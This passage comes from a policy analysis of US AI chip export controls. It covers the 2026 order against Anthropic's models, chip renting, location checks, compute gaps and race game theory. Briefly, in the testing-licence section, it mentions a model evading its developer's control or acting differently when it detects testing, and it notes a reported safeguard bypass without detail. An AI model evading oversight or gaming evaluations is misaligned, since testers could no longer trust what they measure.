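| **AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced)** | Partly, it refers to risks at the frontier of AI | Yes, licences for some transfers of their most powerful closed models | Partly, on security and human rights standards | Yes, countries could raise their caps by agreement |
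| **H200 terms, January 2026** | No | No | Only on site security and customer checks | Yes, 25 per cent of revenue under Trump's separate decision |
| **November 2026** | No, it names rivals' use of computing power | No duties about their models | No | Not for money, but a government's help with enforcement counts in five countries |

The limits of export law can explain the lack of duties on American developers. Export law applies when someone sends technology abroad or gives it to a foreigner, so it mostly doesn't cover a California company that trains a model and uses it in the United States. In September 2024, BIS instead proposed using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The proposal relied on an executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025, and BIS never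 finished the rule.

This explanation doesn't cover foreign buyers. BIS already attaches conditions to licences, including customer checks and laboratory tests, so it could ask Chinese buyers for evidence about their models. The conditions it has chosen instead protect American supply and prevent military use or smuggling. The critics are right that the rules contain no AI safety standard.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

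On 12 June 2026, BIS used export law to order Anthropic to suspend access to two American models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality.

The order came in an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that a particular export needs a licence. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, explained the legal theory to Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod*. If an item needs a licence to leave the country, the government can also require one before a foreigner inside the country receives it. He thought the order probably covered some of Anthropic's own employees, who would have lost access to the models they were working on.

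The letter remains private, and people disagree about what prompted it. Another company had reported a way around the model's safeguards, which alarmed officials. Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said other available models could do the same. At least one security researcher who saw the work considered it defensive research. According to a later report from a single source, officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company.

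Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the letter arrived. Both models were still off when Schneider published the interview on 16 June, so the shutdown lasted at least several days. James Lewis, a technology policy specialist, wrote for CEPA that BIS later lifted the controls as abruptly as it had imposed them.

Lewis thought the government had panicked and exaggerated the danger. He argued that other countries have comparable hacking skills and that China says it has programmes that find software flaws as Mythos does. He expected the episode to push foreign customers towards Chinese open-weight models, which no government can suddenly switch off. He would rather the government required companies to use AI to fix their software. His evidence about other countries weakens the case for a ban, but a model that lets many more people find serious flaws could still add to the danger.

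McGuire was more sympathetic to the administration, which he thought had rightly recognised that powerful models need regulation but had acted without a plan. He found it "insane" that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes still let the chips used to make such models reach China. He also argued that a lead over China gives regulators time to write good rules, and that they are more likely to improvise bad ones if China is close behind.

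The lack of a published standard concerns Hoefer more than whether the order was right. He describes two ways to decide when a model needs export controls. Officials could ask whether the model lets an adversary do something that other tools don't already allow, which is roughly the test Anthropic relied on in its defence. Or they could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. The second test is easier to apply but could cover nearly every frontier model. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models before release under agreements with the main developers, but no public rule specifies which results should lead to which restrictions.

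The order shows that the US government can act against an American developer over a safety concern, but also why export law is poorly suited to this. A flaw in a model's safeguards is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, yet the order restricted only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept using the same models with the same flaw.

### Renting chips instead of selling them

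A control written for safety would need some way to influence what developers do once they have access to chips. One proposal is to rent computing power to Chinese companies while keeping the chips in data centres that the United States or its allies can supervise. The CNAS commentary "America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China" argues that selling chips outright reduces the American lead for little benefit.

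Renting chips to a company instead of selling them also makes its promises easier to enforce. Suppose a Chinese company gets chips that last five years, promises to let outsiders test any powerful model it trains, and breaks that promise after six months. If it rented the chips, the data centre can cut off its access the same day, but if it bought them, it can keep using them for another four and a half years, and the United States can only refuse to sell it more.

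A data centre operator can see who is renting its chips, how many they use, and for how long. From this it can often tell a long training run from ordinary use of a finished model. It usually can't see what the customer is training the model to do, because customers encrypt their data and have good reasons to keep it private. If a Chinese company rents through an intermediary, the operator may not know who the real customer is.

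Renting still gives Chinese developers more compute, so someone who mainly wants a larger American lead has little reason to support it. Anthropic, for example, wants to close off overseas data centres. If the data centre imposes no safety conditions, renting does no more for safety than selling does, except that the supplier can end the rental. The November 2026 rule restricts large rentals, but BIS could use the rule's case-by-case licences to allow supervised ones if it chose to.

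Chinese companies might also refuse to rent chips. A developer that depends on rented chips could lose its whole business in a diplomatic dispute, and Beijing might prefer that it use Chinese chips, even if they are worse.

### Checking where chips are

A seller can also try to check whether its chips have stayed at their intended destination. Nvidia expanded its checks in November 2026, as its chief executive, Jensen Huang, prepared to answer questions in Congress about how its chips had reached China. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that some overseas AI cloud providers must now use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies which chips a provider has and where they are so that the Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery and limit the types and numbers of chips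 it exports to different countries.

Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data centre chips. A single large AI data centre can hold that many, and Nvidia has sold millions. The checks are also company policy, so unless the government requires them, Nvidia could relax them if its sales suffered.

As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require a way of verifying the location of exported AI chips. Exporters would have to report chips that were moved or tampered with, and the government would study further security features. In early December 2026, the bill was still pending with the annual defence bill.

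One way to check a chip's location relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore contacts a chip and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. It can't be in Shanghai, which is nearly 4,000 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but couldn't make the signal arrive sooner.

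The method works less well near a border, where a small error could make a chip appear to be in the wrong country. It also fails if someone extracts the secret key and uses it to respond from another machine. If a smuggler disconnects the chip, inspectors would learn that it had stopped responding, which might justify refusing the customer's next order, but they wouldn't know where it had gone.

Even a perfect location check wouldn't show who was using a chip or whether anyone had tested the model being trained on it. A chip in Malaysia can pass every check while training a model for a company in Shenzhen, which is why the November 2026 rule requires data centres to know their customers.

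Researchers have also proposed hardware that could record how much training a chip does, or stop it from joining a large cluster without permission. This could help inspectors find undeclared training runs, but they would still have to test the finished model to learn whether it was dangerous. A government could use the same hardware to enforce a safety agreement or to switch off a rival's data centres in a trade dispute, so buyers would have reason to distrust the hardware.

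### Licences that depend on safety tests

BIS could go further and make access to chips depend on safety testing, as Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement eventually would. BIS could try a small version without waiting for a treaty, because it already reviews some Chinese applications case by case and sets conditions for approval.

Suppose a Chinese developer applied for 20,000 H200s and BIS agreed to release them in four batches. Before each batch, independent experts would test the developer's newest model for skills such as designing pathogens and breaking into computer networks, and for signs that it might evade its developer's control. They would also check how well the developer guarded the model's weights. If the model failed, the developer would have to fix the problem or agree to keep the model private before receiving more chips.

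The batches would matter because the United States loses most of its influence over a chip after selling it. Under the H200 terms, by contrast, a developer could buy its full allowance and publish a dangerous model the next month without breaking any of the published conditions, as long as it followed the rules on military use and customer access.

Inspectors could test only the models they knew about. A developer might show them a cautious model and train a more dangerous one elsewhere, perhaps on Chinese or smuggled chips. Location checks and records of chip use would make this harder but not impossible. The tests might also miss a dangerous skill, particularly if the model behaved differently when it detected it was being tested.

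Supporters of a large lead also object that if a Chinese developer passed every test, BIS would have to allow it more chips, which might help it catch up faster. For someone who mainly fears a careless developer, a careful Chinese company with 20,000 more chips may be an improvement. But the safety tests do little to address the dangers of a race or of an authoritarian government with very powerful AI, and the extra chips could make those dangers worse.

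Beijing would object too. Outside testers would learn a great deal about China's best models, and Chinese officials would suspect them of sharing what they learned with American intelligence. A neutral laboratory might ease that suspicion, but the officials would probably also ask why American developers could buy the same chips, and better ones, without passing the same tests.

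## How much the controls slow Chinese AI

Unless the controls slow Chinese AI, they can't give safety work more time or do much for American power. To slow it, they must create a chip shortage that leaves Chinese developers with less compute, and having less compute must make their models worse. The effect on compute is large and fairly easy to document, while the effect on models has been much smaller so far.

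### The chips China makes

Researchers compare chips of different strengths by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this method. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei.

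Anthropic's May 2026 paper put Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. McGuire had published the same figures in *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025, using what he called very aggressive assumptions about Huawei. His median case was under 3 per cent in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027.

One of those aggressive assumptions was that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate and four times the Commerce Department's. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make about 800,000. Officials who say Huawei can barely produce chips therefore deserve some scepticism. But much of that output relied on foreign parts, including circuits made by TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of this memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the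 stockpile to run out in 2026.

Memory is now the main limit on Huawei's chip output. Only about 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and half of the total will use a slower kind. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if China devoted 18 times as much capacity to this memory by the end of 2030, which is an optimistic scenario, Huawei would make less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

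Huawei and Nvidia are not their countries' only AI chipmakers. Huawei made only about half of the Chinese AI chips sold in China in 2025, and its rival Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000 in 2026, according to Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher who testified to a House committee. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the world's installed AI computing capacity at two thirds at most, and Google accounts for much of the rest. If all chipmakers were counted, China would probably be making around 5 per cent as much compute as American companies.

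Controls on chipmaking tools, some of which predate the October 2022 chip rules, account for much of this gap. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands not to sell extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Without that pressure, SMIC would have received its first machine in 2019 and might now be second only to TSMC in advanced chips, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). This evidence concerns chipmaking tools, so someone who accepts it could still favor selling finished chips to China.

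### The chips China gets from abroad

Public debate often mixes up the chips that Washington has approved for China, the chips that companies have delivered, and the chips that smugglers have brought in.

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence records covering December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The approved chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, and an MI325X somewhat faster, so if all the approved chips had arrived, their combined computing power would have matched that of Huawei's entire output for 2026. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Tencent alone had approval for 150,000.

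In February, an official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, called the exports so far "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and in November it said that it had stopped. That total covers the whole Hopper family of chips, not just the H200 (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*).

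Several large Chinese internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to the Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Most of those 600,000 can't be in the $2.4 billion, because if Nvidia had sold them all that quarter, the price would have been at most $4,000 each, a small fraction of what such chips cost.

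Washington therefore approved far more H200s than China took. Beijing seems to be the main reason, though Nvidia hasn't explained why it stopped. Feith (2026), who served in both Trump administrations, told the Senate that some people in Beijing may want to push developers towards Huawei, while others may be holding out for Blackwells or already getting better chips by other routes.

One such route was a gap in the rules. Feith says that after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia could apparently buy Blackwell servers. On 31 May 2026, BIS said that these sales need a licence. But companies that had already bought controlled chips without a licence could keep using them until further notice, according to FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls (FDD 2026). Chips bought through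 this gap belong in neither the approved total nor the smuggling estimates, and there seems to be no good public count of them.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Its first method starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists have alleged were smuggled, then adjusts upwards for undetected cases and downwards for allegations that may be false, giving about 530,000. Its second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each seemed to handle, giving about 700,000. An earlier ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 is within the paper's range.

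The median estimate of smuggled compute would be about a third of China's total but only 3 per cent of the world's. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute, and at the bottom they would be a useful second source. The estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they understate how much controlled hardware these companies can use.

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is wider between the largest sites. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

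### The gap between the models

Chan puts Chinese models "several months or more" behind American ones, which fits ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months. In July 2025, AI Frontiers reported no significant gap on standard tests and concluded that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models.

Researchers express the gap in months by taking the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests and finding when an American model first reached it. The result depends on the tests. Developers can train a model to do well on popular ones, which makes the gap look smaller than it would on unfamiliar work. The result also depends on whether researchers date an American model from its completion or its public release. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release, so a comparison of only public models would have missed the most advanced American model at the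 time.

With about seven times as much compute, American developers might seem to deserve a bigger lead. But the compute behind frontier models grows so quickly that even a large shortage sets a developer back by months rather than decades. If a developer has *R* times less compute than the leader, and the leader's effective compute grows *g*-fold each year, then:

months behind = 12 × log R ÷ log g

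Effective compute means the number of chips multiplied by how much developers get out of each one. McGuire says the compute in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that better methods also cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. With the lowest estimate, *g* is 4.2 × 3, or 12.6.

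| Compute disadvantage | Where it might apply | Months behind if only compute grows | Months behind if methods also improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4-fold** | A shortage that would produce roughly today's gap | 12 | 7 |
| **7-fold** | China and the United States since 2022 | 16 | 9 |
| **25-fold** | Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026 | 27 | 15 |
| **100-fold** | Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2028, with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 39 | 22 |

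The last column assumes that Chinese developers learn better methods as soon as American ones do, and that ability depends only on effective compute. Neither assumption is quite true, but the calculation explains how Chinese models can trail by only about half a year despite a sevenfold gap in compute. American companies also split their compute among several competing developers and use much of it to serve customers. A Chinese developer that puts most of its chips into one training run may be closer to its American rivals than the national totals suggest.

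The calculation also gives some support to Anthropic's hope for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If Chinese developers had to rely entirely on Huawei's chips, they might fall 15 to 22 months behind. They wouldn't fall that far at once, because they would keep the chips they already have. And if methods improve 60-fold a year and spread immediately, a 25-fold shortage would set them back only about seven months.

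### What a shortage of chips does

Chinese executives say the chip shortage hurts their companies. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his problem and that money never had been. He has also said that Chinese companies must use two to four times the computing power to get the same results. Allen's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* attributes this to their having to use H800s, which are weaker than H100s. In May 2025, Wang Qi, a vice-president at Tencent's cloud business, called limited computing resources the most severe problem. Executives who want more chips have a reason to complain, but these complaints fit the production figures.

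Wang was talking mainly about how widely people in China could use AI, which may be what the controls limit most. After DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, it had to restrict access, presumably because it lacked the chips to serve everyone. A developer can concentrate its hardware on training one impressive model, but it needs far more hardware to run that model for millions of people.

This could matter more for safety in future. If companies use thousands of copies of a model to do AI research, as some are starting to, a country with a seventh of the compute can run far fewer copies, even if each is nearly as good. The model gap might then widen. This is still a prediction, and there is some evidence against a severe shortage. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may have been idle in 2025, many in badly run data centres owned by state companies.

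### How Chinese developers keep up

Distillation gets most of the attention in Washington, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all described large distillation campaigns by Chinese developers. But Chan thinks distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and can't fully explain China's progress.

He points instead to engineering. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others build models that use only a small part of their parameters for each piece of text, which saves computation. They also store the parameters as less precise numbers, which saves memory. American developers use similar techniques, but the chip shortage gives Chinese developers more reason to work on them. The controls may therefore have pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency, and other developers can benefit because the Chinese developers publish much of what they learn.

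Rented compute may have undermined the controls more directly. Feith says Chinese companies have used advanced chips in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and even Virginia. BIS mostly allowed this until a new rule in November 2026. China could also legally import weaker American chips, and it imported about a million in 2024. Because the controls had these gaps, the evidence to date can't show how far behind Chinese developers would be if the United States enforced the November rule well. That rule is too new to have affected any model.

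### What would have happened without the controls

Nobody can observe the gap that would exist without the controls, but Nvidia's earlier sales offer a starting point for a guess.

Before the controls, the company earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. If China would otherwise have had that share of the world's AI compute, instead of 10 per cent, its developers would have 2 to 2.5 times as much as they do now. By the formula above, the shortage would have set them back about three to four months if methods improve threefold a year, or six to eight if only compute grows. This is a rough guess, but it suggests that the controls' effect is much smaller than the difference in chip production, though still worth having if a few months matter.

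The true figure could be lower because Chinese companies also have less money. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Beijing might also have limited imports to protect Huawei, as it did with the H200.

The figure could also be higher. McGuire thinks Chinese cloud companies spend little mainly because they can't buy enough chips. If so, their low spending is partly an effect of the controls. Allen thinks the first cluster of a million AI chips might have been in China without the controls. The guess above also leaves out the controls on chipmaking tools. If SMIC had bought extreme-ultraviolet machines in 2019, China might now make large numbers of good chips itself.

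### The case for selling chips

Some people who want the United States to lead in AI, including David Sacks, would sell China more chips to keep its developers on American technology. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that keeping American companies out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors. Kessler defended the H200 sales in January, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

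The think tank ITIF makes the fullest version of this case in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, written in May 2025. ITIF argues that chip designers need huge sales to pay for the next generation of chips, and that the American market alone can't provide them. When the United States cuts off China, Chinese companies get a guaranteed market and a reason to improve. ITIF would still keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. It would also block sales of the best chipmaking tools, which it considers much easier to control than the chips themselves.

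The Chinese market has moved in the direction ITIF feared. Nvidia held 90 per cent or more of it before 2023, but in 2025 Chinese chips made up 41 per cent. Forkast reports that the research firm Bernstein expects Chinese suppliers to have 55 per cent by 2027, and that Huang admitted in May 2026 that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that leading Chinese models already perform well on Chinese hardware.

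But if American companies can't sell in China, Huawei's market share will rise even if it makes too few chips to meet Chinese developers' demand. Huawei's hardware is also harder to use. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on it with help from Huawei's engineers, couldn't complete a run, and went back to Nvidia.

Allen disputes that controls are what drive China towards self-sufficiency. China came to dominate solar panels and built a formidable electric car industry without any comparable American controls. He concedes that American restrictions on the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 alarmed Chinese leaders and made them want their own suppliers much more. The memory maker YMTC put more than 800 people to work on removing American technology in 2019, when no significant controls applied to it. But wanting to make advanced chips is different from being able to. He also expects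 that if the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, take them apart and continue building its own.

The events of 2026 count against the case for selling chips to China. The strategy works only if China is willing to depend on American chips, and Beijing restricted imports when Washington offered the H200. Supporters of sales can reply that Beijing had learned from years of controls not to trust American supply. That may be right, but it does little for the case for selling now, because Beijing would probably still distrust American supply even if Congress repealed the controls.

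Chan thinks the controls slow Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. If so, whether the controls are worthwhile depends on when the most dangerous AI arrives.

### Whether the controls pay only if powerful AI is near

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that the case for controls depends mainly on timing. If superintelligence is a few years away and needs the best chips, delaying China even briefly could give the United States a decisive and permanent advantage. If not, the controls make American companies lose their largest foreign market to Huawei, and the delay has little strategic value. The article favours looser controls on the grounds that AI progress has levelled off. It also notes that the Chinese company Zhipu built a model with strong coding skills using only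 Chinese chips.

The article appeared in February 2026, two months before Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, and its judgement about progress now looks wrong. But its conditional argument doesn't depend on that judgement.

If Huawei remains far behind Nvidia through 2030, as Epoch AI forecasts, the harm from speeding up Chinese chipmaking would come mostly after 2030. Anyone who expects the critical period before then, as Amodei does, can largely discount that harm. For someone who expects it in the late 2030s, the forecasts offer little guidance, and the case for selling chips is much stronger.

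The safety argument depends less on superintelligence than the argument about power does. A model could help someone make a pathogen long before one could win a war, so a delay could be useful even if superintelligence never arrived.

### How compute controls lose force

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies how falling training costs and other changes could undermine an international agreement that would stop anyone from training models with more than a set amount of compute. Such an agreement is more ambitious than chip export controls, but much of what he says also applies to them.

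In November 2026, BIS set its limit on overseas data centres at roughly 750 H100s for Chinese customers. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s to train today. If the compute required falls threefold a year, then after about four and a half years, 750 H100s could train the model just as quickly. If it falls 60-fold a year, they could do so after only 14 months. BIS could keep lowering the limit, but it would soon be checking ordinary businesses and university laboratories.

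Developers may also learn to train one model across many small sites, which would make a limit on each site less useful, or to make a finished model more capable by running it longer on each problem. Barnett counts better methods among the changes that are almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget them.

He thinks tracking new chips is easier than finding old ones, because new chips come from so few factories. If the export controls push China into building its own supply chain, more of the world's chips will come from factories that the United States and its allies can't monitor. Smuggled chips are also hard to trace. The controls could therefore slow China for a few years but leave governments less able to restrain dangerous AI afterwards, when they might most want to.

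### Open-weight models and nonproliferation

Another problem for the nonproliferation argument is that training a model takes far more chips than running it. Barnett gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training a frontier model, while a cluster of a few chips can run it. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Once a developer publishes them, chip controls do little to stop people who could never have trained such a model from using it.

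Many leading Chinese developers publish their models in this way. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and that Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Most of the best American models remain closed. So a dangerous new skill that first appears in a closed American model may reach the rest of the world when a Chinese developer catches up and publishes its own model.

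Suppose an American company trains a model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and keeps it closed. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and publish an equivalent model as soon as they have one, everyone gets access to that guidance seven months later. If tighter controls put them 15 months behind, the world gets eight more months to prepare. That's a real benefit, but it ends when the model is published. It also disappears if an American or European developer publishes a similar model first, which no restriction on chip sales to China would prevent.

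The controls might even encourage Chinese companies to publish their models. A company with too few chips to serve customers around the world can still win users by letting them run its models on their own hardware. Chinese companies have other reasons to publish, such as attracting developers who don't want to pay American prices, so it's hard to say how much the shortage adds. If Anthropic is right that Chinese companies are moving away from publishing their best models, delaying these companies will do more for nonproliferation, because fewer of the models they eventually build will reach everyone else.

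## Whether a larger lead makes developers more careful

Even if the controls add months to the American lead, the lead-time argument holds only if a larger lead makes developers more careful. Researchers have examined that step with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Nobody can measure most of the numbers in their models, but the models show which assumptions the argument needs.

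### A simple race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, its AI has a 60 per cent chance of working as intended and a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

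A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can do one of two things:

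- It can let the leader win, which gives it an expected payoff of *s* × (1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which gives it an expected payoff of almost *s* − *D*.

Overtaking pays if *s* − *D* > *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to:

*s* > *D* ÷ *e*

The leader therefore chooses a level of care equal to *D* ÷ *e*, because taking more would let the follower cut corners and win, while taking less would raise the risk of disaster for no gain. When *D* is larger than *e*, the leader can choose complete safety. Armstrong and his co-authors state the same result without the algebra.

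| Leader's safety | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Enmity of 0.5** | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Enmity of 1** | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In its simplest form, Amodei's argument holds in this model. With an enmity of 0.5, tripling the lead cuts the chance of disaster from 80 to 40 per cent.

The model puts the lead, *D*, on the same scale as safety by dividing the lead in months by the months that complete safety would take. Amodei once guessed that developers might need six months to make their systems safe. If he was right, today's lead of six to seven months already makes *D* at least 1. American developers could then take the time for complete safety at any level of enmity, and a longer lead over China would add no safety. The controls matter more if safety takes longer. If it takes two years and enmity is 0.5, a six-month lead gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 12-month lead gives 1.

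### How enmity can cancel the benefit

A policy that widens the lead may also make the follower more hostile. Chip controls then raise the leader's safety only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. Suppose the controls raise enmity from 0.5 to 1. If the lead grows from 0.1 to 0.3, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to only 0.3, when it would have reached 0.6 without the extra enmity. If the lead grows only to 0.2, safety stays at 0.2, and if it grows only to 0.15, safety falls.

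Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the follower's, which here means how much China would mind an American victory. This makes the problem worse for chip controls, because they are much more likely to change opinions in Beijing than in Washington.

The damage is limited, though, because enmity in this model can't go above 1. If Chinese leaders' enmity was already 0.9, the controls could raise it by a ninth at most, and even a slightly longer lead would make up for that. The objection is strongest if relations were fairly good before the controls and the controls made them much worse.

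Enmity also depends on how much the loser expects to suffer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that states would take few risks to get a slightly better fighter jet before a bitter rival, since losing would do them little harm. A Chinese official who believes that falling three years behind in AI would leave China's military hopelessly outmatched has good reason to fear losing, whatever the chip rules are.

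Some assumptions about what governments want make the size of the lead irrelevant. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a government judges its security by its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Giving up a given amount of capability for safety then lowers this measure by the same amount whether the government is one month ahead or thirty. Sullivan's aim of "as large of a lead as possible" roughly reflects this thinking.

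### Luck and secrecy

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and his co-authors add luck to the model and call a race decisive if a small advantage almost guarantees victory. When the outcome is mostly luck, cutting corners gains a state very little, so both sides stay careful even when they are close. If luck plays no part, the leader's safety is again *D* ÷ *e*.

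They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when they would have a bomb. They spent heavily to build it quickly, and in 1945 they went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that such a weapon might ignite the atmosphere. Amodei's view that enough chips will reliably produce very powerful AI amounts to a belief that the race is decisive. If he is right, a close race is especially dangerous and a larger lead especially useful.

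How careful developers are also depends on what each side knows about the other's progress. Two states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but both cut corners if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open knowledge of each side's progress usually makes a race safer, but makes it more dangerous when the race is highly decisive and enmity is high.

A state that wrongly thinks it is behind may rush needlessly. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, when it had 40, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4.

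Chip controls probably make American officials more likely to misjudge how far behind China is, since they give Chinese companies a reason to hide their hardware. Epoch AI's highest estimate of smuggled computing power is more than five times its lowest. An official who assumes the highest figure will think China is closer than it probably is. Published models give a better idea of where Chinese developers stand, but they are reassuring only if they show a large gap.

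The paper also covers the case where the loser as well as the winner can cause a disaster. Both sides then take less care, because each bears the full burden of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit. AI seems to fit this case better, since several companies train and release powerful models every year. A Chinese developer could still have an accident even if the United States is ahead.

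### When the laggard gambles

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study a race in which the side that is behind can still win by luck. Two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy what it has. The most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning and the highest chance of causing a disaster. A state that knows more can get the same performance at less risk.

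A trailing developer with almost no chance of winning has little reason to take risks, so it waits. But one that is capable and would hate to lose deploys the best system it can build before understanding it properly. If that developer caught up, it could compete just as well with a version it understood better, so the race would be safer if the two sides were level.

Under certain conditions, the result depends on enmity multiplied by how well the laggard's cruder technology works:

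- If the product is high, an unequal race is more dangerous than a tie.
- If it is moderate, a tie is more dangerous.
- If it is very low, both sides wait until the technology is safe.

For chip controls, this means the first few months of extra lead could do harm even if a much larger lead would do good. A hostile rival that is careful when level might become reckless if it fell slightly behind, but would become cautious again if it fell so far behind that it had no hope of winning. Chinese developers are about half a year behind and make excellent AI models, so they look more like capable laggards than hopeless ones. But the laggard in this model is trying to win a decisive military or political advantage, and there is little sign so far that Beijing is using AI to pursue one.

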